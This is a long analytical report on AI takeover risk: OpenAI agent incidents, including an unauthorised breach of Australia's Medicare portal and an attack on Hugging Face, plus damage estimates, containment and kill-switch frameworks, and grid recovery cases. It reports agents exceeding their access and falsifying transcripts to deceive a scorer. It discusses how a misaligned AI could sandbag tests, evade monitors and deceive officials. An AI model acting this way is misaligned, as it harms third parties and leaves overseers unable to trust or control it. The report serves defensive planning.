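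OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. It waited another 29 days to tell the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, describes delays on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email, exactly three months after the breach.

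The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way the company had reported the breach. He said the agent might also have reached three other government systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October.

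The reaction was strong for a breach that exposed no known personal data. Much of the anger was about the delay, which suggests that governments may judge an AI company partly by how it behaves after an incident, regardless of how much harm the incident caused.

### Why the reporting laws did not apply

The technology newsletter Platformer points out that nothing required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. Two American states had passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but the laws were written mainly for those that cause much greater harm.

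California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Neither OpenAI incident injured anyone, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion.

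Another category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI come closest to this, but the agents were trying to deceive a scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts. The category matters for failed takeover attempts because a company that caught an AI before it acted would have no injuries to report, so its duty to tell anyone might depend entirely on whether it accepted that the AI had been deceiving it.

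New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds and a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 2027. With lower thresholds, California's law would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by about 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to California officials, and the law exempts such reports from public-records requests.

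### Lessons for a real attempt

Detection would probably be harder in a real takeover attempt. OpenAI took eight days to notice agents that were crashing services, posting tens of thousands of messages and explaining themselves in writing. An AI that wanted control would have reason to avoid all three. It could also plant false evidence about where it came from, whereas the agents in July left traces that let two cooperative companies identify their origin within a day. If the companies had been rivals in hostile countries, each might have thought the other had attacked deliberately.

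The public would also depend heavily on what the developer chose to reveal. OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack once it understood what had happened, and even called it a "warning shot", but the victim had already gone public by then. OpenAI was slower to disclose incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed, as in the Medicare case. Willison (2026) describes another attack by OpenAI agents, on the software library RubyGems in May, that had also gone undisclosed.

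The incidents least resemble a takeover attempt in how the agents reacted to being shut out. When their Hugging Face credentials stopped working, one agent decided to wait in case the service was down for maintenance, and another posted on the message board that the route no longer worked. An AI seeking power would be more likely to look for another way in, or to have prepared one.

The incident also provides little evidence about recovery from serious damage. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster and withdrew the research model. Six days after reporting that it had shut down the whole model family, OpenAI found another version of that model still running. Nobody had to restore electricity, hospitals or food supplies, and the engineers could still rely on their own phones and computers.

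## How much damage a failed attempt could do

The OpenAI incidents injured nobody, but a failed takeover attempt could kill more people than any war in history. In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill every human being and concluded that this would be very hard. But their reasons for expecting survivors would still hold if billions of people died.

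### RAND's study of human extinction

Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

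Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (a long period of cold and darkness caused by smoke from burning cities).

The researchers found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The researchers thought engineered pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule out extinction or say whether it was likely.

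The third route was malicious geoengineering, in which an AI secretly arranges the manufacture of gases that heat the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. RAND considered this "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear what part AI would play, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the full report.

Vermeer's team concluded that in all three cases the AI would fail unless it made extinction its objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded or deceived people for long enough to finish, and could keep running with nobody left to maintain it. Vermeer thinks developers might create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

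The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a very capable AI need not limit itself to three methods people have already thought of. It also pointed out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people, although the figure leaves out those who died in the earlier fighting. Once in control, an AI could take its time over anything else it wanted to do.

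This is a good objection to treating extinction as the test of whether AI is dangerous. In the Rotterdam example, the bombing stopped because the Dutch surrendered. In a failed takeover attempt people do not surrender, so an AI that had counted on a quick surrender might go on to do far more damage than it had planned.

### What the study implies about failure

An AI could fail to meet any of RAND's four requirements, and some of these failures would do far more damage than others. An AI that cannot hide its plans may be stopped before it hurts anyone. One without access to physical systems can still do harm through computers and through the people it deceives. Whether the AI aims for extinction matters less to the amount of damage, because an AI that seeks power can kill a great many people without trying to kill everyone.

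The last requirement is the most worrying. RAND expects that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then fail, but only after killing a large part of humanity.

An attempt counts as failed only if some human institution survives with enough power to act against the AI. That limits the damage a failed attempt could do, but the limit is very high. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and its government stayed in power throughout. If the whole world lost the same share today, more than a billion people would die.

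### Published estimates for severe cases

Nobody has published a credible estimate of the damage a failed takeover attempt could do, but researchers have estimated the harm from several kinds of disaster that an AI might cause.

The best-known estimate for an attack on finance comes from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major payments system. They estimated that the attack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by likelihood. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion. Lloyd's gives the mildest a 3.32% chance of happening within five years and the most extreme a 0.12% chance, so the mildest carries more than four-fifths of the weight in the average.

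Those odds would not apply to an AI that was trying to cripple the economy, because it would aim for the worst case. The $16 trillion figure is therefore the better guide. Even that could be too low, since the scenario involves one payments system and an AI might attack several at once. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

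A severe solar storm can damage satellites and power grids at the same time, so it gives a rough idea of the harm from losing communications and electricity together. Insurance Post's *Lloyd’s predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss* gives a range of $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion in losses over five years. A deliberate attack could be worse, because the attacker could choose targets and interfere with repairs.

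In a July 2026 report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe sets the threshold for a catastrophic cyberattack on the US grid at a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. This is the clearest figure for power grids alone, though it is not a forecast. Such a blackout would mean about 17 billion person-hours without electricity, some 10,000 times the disruption from any cyberattack on a grid so far.

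COVID-19 is a real example of the damage a pathogen can do. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths beyond what earlier trends predicted. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease itself. The larger number also includes unrecorded COVID-19 deaths and deaths from other causes when health care broke down. It is more useful for judging a failed takeover attempt, which would also disrupt hospitals and record-keeping. *Global health 2050* values the welfare lost in the pandemic, a broader measure than lost output, at 39% of the world's income in 2019.

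A future pandemic could be worse. Lloyd's (2024) modelled one that would cost $13.6 trillion on average over five years and $41.7 trillion, or 6.4% of world output, in the most extreme version. The worst payments attack would cost about 2.5% by the same measure. Neither COVID-19 nor this scenario shows how much damage a pathogen chosen to do harm might cause. RAND thought various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future, but an AI would need either human help or capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory doubts that this would hold an AI back for long, since it might hire people.

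The largest estimates are for nuclear war. Robock, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *How an India-Pakistan nuclear war could start—and have global consequences*, estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would directly kill 50 to 125 million people, depending on the size of the weapons. Famine could kill many more. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate of over 2 billion deaths from such a war and over 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

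The famine estimates assume that burning cities send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests for years, and that countries stop trading food. The review also cites a rival team that expects much less soot. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, but accepts that the uncertainties are real.

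The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, found that each step from explosion to famine adds uncertainty, and it did not settle the dispute. The estimate of 5 billion deaths assumes more than twice as many warheads as the review's largest scenario, which uses 2,000. That estimate is best read as a possible outcome of a very large war, not the expected outcome of any nuclear exchange.

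| Event | Deaths | Economic loss | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a payments system | Not estimated | $3.5 trillion on average, up to $16 trillion | 5 years | Lloyd’s |
| Solar storm | Not estimated | $2.4 trillion on average, up to $9.1 trillion | 5 years | Insurance Post |
| Blackout for 100 million Americans | Not estimated | Not estimated | About a week | GovAI |
| COVID-19 (actual) | 22.1 million | 39% of one year's world income, in lost welfare | 2020–2023 | WHO; *Global health 2050* |
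| Future pandemic | Not estimated | $13.6 trillion on average, up to $41.7 trillion | 5 years | Lloyd’s |
| India–Pakistan nuclear war, direct deaths | 50–125 million | Not estimated | The war itself | Robock and colleagues |
| India–Pakistan nuclear war, with famine | Over 2 billion | Not estimated | Years | *Extinction of the human species* |
| US–Russia nuclear war, with famine | Over 5 billion | Not estimated | Years | *Extinction of the human species* |

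None of these figures is an upper bound. The economic losses are hard to compare with the deaths, because a model of lost output can estimate a smaller loss from a disaster that kills many poor people than from one that closes stock exchanges.

### What might limit the harm

An AI that depends on human industry for electricity, spare parts and data centre staff might destroy itself by wrecking the economy. This is a good reason to expect some restraint from an AI that thinks it is winning, but a much weaker one once the AI is losing. An AI that expects engineers to switch it off within hours has no further use for power stations, and it might carry out threats that it had made only to bargain.

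An AI might also need only a small part of human industry. It could protect the power supply to a few data centres while blacking out the cities around them. And an AI that wants to limit the damage may be unable to. It might start a war between two countries to distract them, then be unable to stop it before the fighting destroyed the factories that made its chips.

Another reason for optimism is that an AI that acts too early will probably have few resources. Human attackers on power grids, some of them working for governments, have never come close to causing the blackout that van der Merwe describes, and a weak AI might do no better. However, governments may have held back for fear of retaliation, and the threat of retaliation might not deter an AI about to be replaced.

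Attacks are also becoming cheaper. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, finds that AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. BIS estimates that some of the cheaper models can run an attack for as little as $50 to $100. An AI could also easily gain control of physical machines. RAND warns in another paper that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although it thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

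An AI may not need weapons of its own to cause a disaster. RAND examined three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, and in one of them the AI uses false messages about an enemy or false technical data to deceive the people who can order a launch. A weak AI that is good at deception might therefore do far more damage than its own resources would allow, though it would have to get past government safeguards against false alarms.

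People would also fight back, which could work well against an AI running on ordinary servers. The attack on Hugging Face ended once the agents stopped running or lost their access. But defenders may have less time in future. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Union's financial risk board (ESRB), lists the "collapse of defensive time buffers" among the effects of AI on cyber risk.

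The finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, have approved exercises in which officials practise responding to AI attacks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). RAND has run exercises on a more extreme scenario, in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan drawn up before a crisis.

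The defenders' countermeasures could add to the harm, especially in a nuclear crisis, because a government that mistakes a faked attack for a real one may retaliate against an innocent country.

### Harm that outlasts the AI

These limits are all weakest against harm that spreads by itself. Once an epidemic had begun, the AI's need for human industry would not limit it, and switching off the AI would not cure the people infected. The number of deaths would depend much more on how easily the disease spread and how often it killed than on how many computers the AI had.

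COVID-19 shows how long such harm can last even when people respond on a huge scale and nobody is working against them. Almost half of the excess deaths came in 2021, after the first vaccines were available, and WHO estimates another 3.3 million in 2023. After a failed takeover attempt, governments might be fighting an epidemic while their laboratories and communications were still out of order.

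Malicious software can also outlast its author. NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. People can usually rebuild computers faster than they can stop a pandemic, but a program that destroys data can do permanent damage if it also reaches the backups.

Other harms would continue because one system depends on another. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez et al., 2025) treats a worldwide loss of electricity or industry as a threat to food production, since modern farming depends on both. A blackout that began as a bargaining tactic could therefore lead to hunger if it were long and widespread enough. Soot from a nuclear war could reduce harvests for years, regardless of what happened to the AI that helped start the war.

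Financial losses could persist because people no longer trusted financial records. If an AI had secretly altered a bank's records, for instance, customers might doubt their balances even after the bank had removed the AI from its computers. The bank would have to find a copy of the records from before the tampering and convince customers that it was accurate.

### What an upper bound would require

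To set a true upper bound on the damage, researchers would need to know how deadly and contagious a pathogen could be, how quickly people could protect themselves from it, how much soot burning cities would produce, and how leaders would behave after a false warning. A UN panel is due to publish a study in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, which may improve estimates of the soot but is very unlikely to show how leaders would behave.

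Anyone estimating the damage would also have to know which banks, power companies and hospitals depend on the same software, and how long cities can keep water and food moving without electricity. Governments could find out much of this now by requiring companies to report what they depend on and by testing how well they manage without it.

Adding up the separate estimates would understate the damage, because each disaster can make the others worse. The full RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, warns that a much smaller human population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". A country that could cope with an epidemic or a month-long blackout alone might collapse if both came at once.

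Finally, an upper bound on the damage would depend on what the AI could do when it acted. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but a misaligned AI would have a reason to do badly on those tests, so a bound based on its results could be far too low.

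## Stopping a rogue AI and removing its surviving copies

The damage from a takeover attempt depends partly on how quickly people stop the AI and how much they break in the process. Researchers have published several plans for the hours and weeks after an attack begins.

Gruetzemacher's framework of containment, neutralization and recovery focuses most on what happens once an AI is out of control. It also covers resilience, the work people do in advance to survive both the attack and the measures that stop it.

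However, it assumes that people already know an AI is attacking them. Two other plans deal more with the time before that. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), covers detection, escalation and containment. It finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices.

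Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is mostly about prevention. It proposes restricting where organisations use AI, what an AI can access and what it has permission to do. Emergency response plans are only one of its measures, but Stix and colleagues expect people to need them. They argue that malfunctions could still cause a loss of control even if researchers solved misalignment.

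### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What people may shut down | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AIs against it | Automatic off switches, compulsory human approval |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks, robots | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination | Emergency orders from regulators, division of national networks |
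| 2 | Power and factories | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt. An AI that has spread beyond its original data centre has probably reached more than two or three others, so responders may have to go from closing one building to disrupting a whole region.

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify, which makes the first hours valuable. Later, it may be running on equipment that authorities can't easily find or control, and Class 1 measures may not reach it. Even fairly weak AIs could be hard to remove if they had spread to enough devices.

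### Circuit breakers and escalation

Disconnection is usually enough to end an accident, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of increasingly severe responses to a hostile AI, in which more senior officials approve the higher steps. Responders would keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where escalation is partly meant to signal to an enemy, but its main purpose here is to keep the response proportionate.

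Some early circuit breakers exist. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts still depends on people, but the company wants these alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from the software company Salesforce that can stop a single request, an agent or everything on a company's account.

An automatic shutdown won't trigger if monitoring misses the attack. Scribner reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

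False alarms are also a problem, because blacking out a country by mistake could kill people, whereas shutting down one data centre costs money. Gruetzemacher therefore advises against most automatic triggers for Class 2 measures. A possible exception is an emergency in which an AI has already prevented officials from responding.

Responders would also have to work out early whether they were facing an accident or an attack, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to do this. If they mistook an attack for an accident, they might reset the circuit breaker and let the AI back in. The opposite mistake could leave a country without networks for weeks after the danger had passed.

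### When a shutdown does less harm than the AI

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident's damage is at least roughly as great as the damage the measures would do. It makes most sense to count the damage still to come, because a shutdown cannot undo deaths that have already happened. The framework includes no figures, so the following example uses invented ones.

Suppose an AI has attacked hospitals and water systems and killed 40 people. Officials think there is a 2% chance it will kill 5 million more people and a 98% chance it will kill nobody else. Disconnecting the country's networks for a week would kill 3,000 people, for example because emergency calls would fail, but would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%. Shutting down the electricity as well would raise the death toll from the response to 60,000 and cut the risk to 0.1%.

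| Choice | Deaths from the response | Expected further deaths from the AI | Expected total | Expected total if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Disconnect networks | 3,000 | 25,000 | 28,000 | 128,000 |
| Shut down power as well | 60,000 | 5,000 | 65,000 | 85,000 |

At a 2% risk, the simple rule would allow the power shutdown, because the 100,000 deaths expected without it exceed the 60,000 it would cause. But disconnecting the networks alone would prevent most of those 100,000 deaths. Cutting the power as well would save another 20,000 lives on average and cause another 57,000 deaths. Officials should therefore compare each measure with the next milder one, not only with doing nothing. In this example, the power shutdown becomes the best choice once the risk exceeds 5.7%.

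Stopping an attack may hurt far more people than the attack has hurt so far. In this example, the AI had killed 40 people, and the government's network shutdown kills 3,000. The shutdown is still the right decision, even though in 98 cases out of 100 the AI would have killed nobody else. But the public would see both death tolls, and officials who expected to be blamed for the shutdown might wait too long to order it.

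Gruetzemacher would allow Class 2 measures only with extremely high confidence in the threat and approval at the highest political level, a much stricter standard than the 5.7% in the example. The near-certain harm from a blackout is a good reason for caution, especially since an estimate of a small risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But Gruetzemacher also accepts that high confidence may be impossible to reach quickly. A government that insisted on it might not use the measures in time.

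Longer shutdowns also do more harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause supply chains to collapse, and that Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

### Whether officials could cut the power

The calculation assumes that a government can carry out the measure it chooses. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Even if officials cut the grid supply, backup power might keep the AI running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent cases.

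Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized company that adapts a leading AI model for cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while feeding the company false records. The model's developer cannot shut the agent down because it has no control over the agent or the computers. Cutting the power is most useful in a case like this, where the AI is only moderately dangerous and people know where it is running. It is unlikely to help if the AI can move elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order.

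The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to suspend or shut down an AI. The department could do so if the AI's unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in damage. It could also do so if the AI tried to resist shutdown or hide its actions from monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. The company could appeal, but would have to obey the order during the appeal.

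The bill would do little in the white paper's example. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI, so the mid-sized company would probably be exempt unless the department widened the definition. The original developer might be covered, but it could not carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to do it.

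### RAND's global options

Shutting down individual data centres would not be enough to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion in space that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Even then, the walls of data centres might protect the computers inside, while the pulse could badly damage the power grids that people depend on. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. If the AI survived, the damage would leave people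 much less able to fight it.

A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. It would also disrupt banks, public safety and the control systems of essential infrastructure. The internet has no master switch, and most of the organisations that run its main networks are outside US control. Disabling a small number of major connections could interrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. A successful shutdown would still leave the AI's copies in place, and people would have to coordinate removing them without the internet.

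The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. One type would spread through computers and use up the resources the rogue AI needed, while another would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could. But nobody has built them, and a tool independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself escape human control. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing copies after containment, since they could not immediately cut the AI off from its infrastructure.

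Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a spread is therefore essential. This conclusion doesn't rule out every response, because the paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. Vermeer also argues that countries could do much more if they agreed on a joint response in advance. They would also need to agree on who was attacking them. In RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that identifying the source was key to shaping the international response.

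### Confirming that no copy survives

Containment can succeed while copies of the AI remain. Gruetzemacher warns that if people then reconnect the networks, they may face the same threat again. The AI might also have learned from its failure. A copy can lie unused on a computer for months, so a lack of activity is weak evidence that the AI is gone. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so responders have many more places to search.

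A careful search can lower the risk without removing it. Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that a copy survives, and that their search would find a surviving copy four times out of five. If they find nothing, the chance that one survives is still

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

An equally good, fully independent second search would reduce this to about 4%. Repeating the first search might hardly help, because it could miss the same copy again for the same reason.

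A contained AI may still be running, and it might try to persuade or deceive the people removing it. They would have to be cautious about anything it told them and any records it could have altered.

Responders therefore have to decide how much risk to accept, while every day of waiting adds to the harm from the shutdown. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while engineers check them. Responders could also lift the shutdown measures one at a time, for example by restoring electricity while keeping networks disconnected. However, some of the equipment that runs a modern power grid may need a network.

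Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that no copies survived, but it would be enormously expensive. Gruetzemacher expects governments to consider it only after a disaster that came close to threatening human survival. In most other cases, they would probably reopen networks while there was still a small chance that a copy survived. They would need to keep monitoring long after services returned and be ready to disconnect the same systems again.

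Deleting every copy could also destroy evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights of a model they shut down, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of its research model after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators may need the weights to find out what went wrong, but keeping them means someone has to guard a working copy of the rogue AI.

### Resilience and deterrence

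Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can make an attack easier to stop and the response less harmful. Engineers could build robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorization. The Center for a New American Security proposed a similar mechanism for AI chips in 2024, according to Scribner, though countries would have to coordinate to get it into every advanced chip. Governments could also prepare emergency supplies of food, medicine and electricity to make shutdowns less deadly. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on their findings.

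*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences strong enough to stop a rogue superintelligent AI would also protect people from one obeying a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Such defences would be very hard to build.

Gruetzemacher also thinks that resilience could deter an AI from attacking, because it would be less sure of winning. But an AI may not believe that a government would go through with a shutdown that could kill thousands of its own citizens. In the example above, an AI could calculate that a government facing a 2% risk would do better to leave the power on.

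Preparation is the best answer to this objection. If emergency supplies cut the deaths from a response that includes a power shutdown from 60,000 to 10,000, the total expected deaths at a 2% risk would fall to 15,000, well below the 28,000 expected from disconnecting networks alone. The government would then have good reason to carry out its threat, which would give the AI good reason to believe it.

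Deterrence would still fail against an AI with nothing to lose. If better defences halved the AI's chances in the earlier timing example, its chance of success would be 5% if it acted at once and 3% if it waited, so it would still attack. Gruetzemacher likewise expects that an AI facing imminent replacement might take large risks even against strong defences.

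## How power grids and computer networks were restored in Ukraine, at Maersk and in Spain

After people stop a rogue AI, they have to repair what it broke and restart whatever they shut down to stop it. Nobody has had to do this after an AI attack, but engineers have restored Ukraine's power grid and the shipping company Maersk's computer network after human hackers sabotaged them. In 2025, engineers also restarted the grids of Spain and Portugal after an accidental blackout. Basic service came back within hours or days, though the computer systems behind it sometimes took much longer.

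### Switching by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers took over the controls at a Ukrainian power company. Operators saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect parts of the grid. The hackers attacked three regional companies within 30 minutes of each other and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

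The hackers had also prepared to obstruct the repairs. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that they had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. While the breakers were opening, the hackers corrupted the devices that carry commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, even if they got their computers back. The hackers also wiped computers, interfered with backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

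The companies still restored power in about six hours. They took the control system offline and sent engineers to work the breakers by hand, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes. The hackers had opened breakers at more than 50 substations but done little damage to the grid. They had probably also lost their own means of opening the breakers again when they destroyed the link to the substations.

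Returning to normal took far longer, and the companies were still running the substations by hand more than two months later. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that automation was lost for almost a year. They credit the quick restoration to operators who "still knew how to run things manually", not to good cyber defences. E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack's effect on the power system as low, because the outage reached few of the country's customers and lasted only hours.

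A second attack, in December 2016, hit one transmission substation near Kyiv. It cut 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. Engineers switched to manual control, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about 75 minutes.

This time, software opened the breakers without a person at the controls. Lee and Conway write that it did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. The software also seems to have been designed to cause damage when engineers restored the power. Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, reports on an analysis by the security company Dragos, which reconstructed the attack from network records. After opening the breakers, the software wiped the station's computers and then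 tried to disable four protective relays, which cut the current when it becomes dangerous. If engineers had turned the power back on without the relays, an overload could have wrecked a transformer or a power line.

The trap failed, probably because the hackers had sent the commands to the wrong network addresses. Backup relays might have prevented the damage anyway. Dragos inferred the plan from the order of events and could be wrong. But its theory would explain why the hackers built such elaborate software for an attack that caused only a one-hour blackout.

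### Rebuilding Maersk's network

Computers can take longer to restore than electricity. On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware crippled the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk within seven minutes. Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, said in a talk that the malware had destroyed nearly 50,000 laptops and disabled the company's internet phones (The Daily Swig, *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*). Maersk no longer knew what was in its containers, so staff had to check them by hand.

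The hardest loss for Maersk to replace was its directory, the record of its users, its computers and what each was allowed to do. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, held the directory. *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), which quotes the magazine WIRED, explains that each domain controller backed up the others. Nobody had planned for losing them all at once. Maersk had backups of almost all its other servers, three to seven days old, but it could not rebuild the network without the directory.

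According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server offline just before the attack. The office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to the recovery team in Britain would have taken days, and none of its staff had a British visa. According to WIRED's account, quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Powell placed the surviving copy in Lagos instead, but also said that a power cut saved it.

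Maersk took nine days to restore the directory. Powell called that "not good enough" and thought the target should be 24 hours. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying that it installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in about ten days, a job he said would normally take at least six months. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* reports that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. The two figures are compatible if the ten days covered only the most urgent work.

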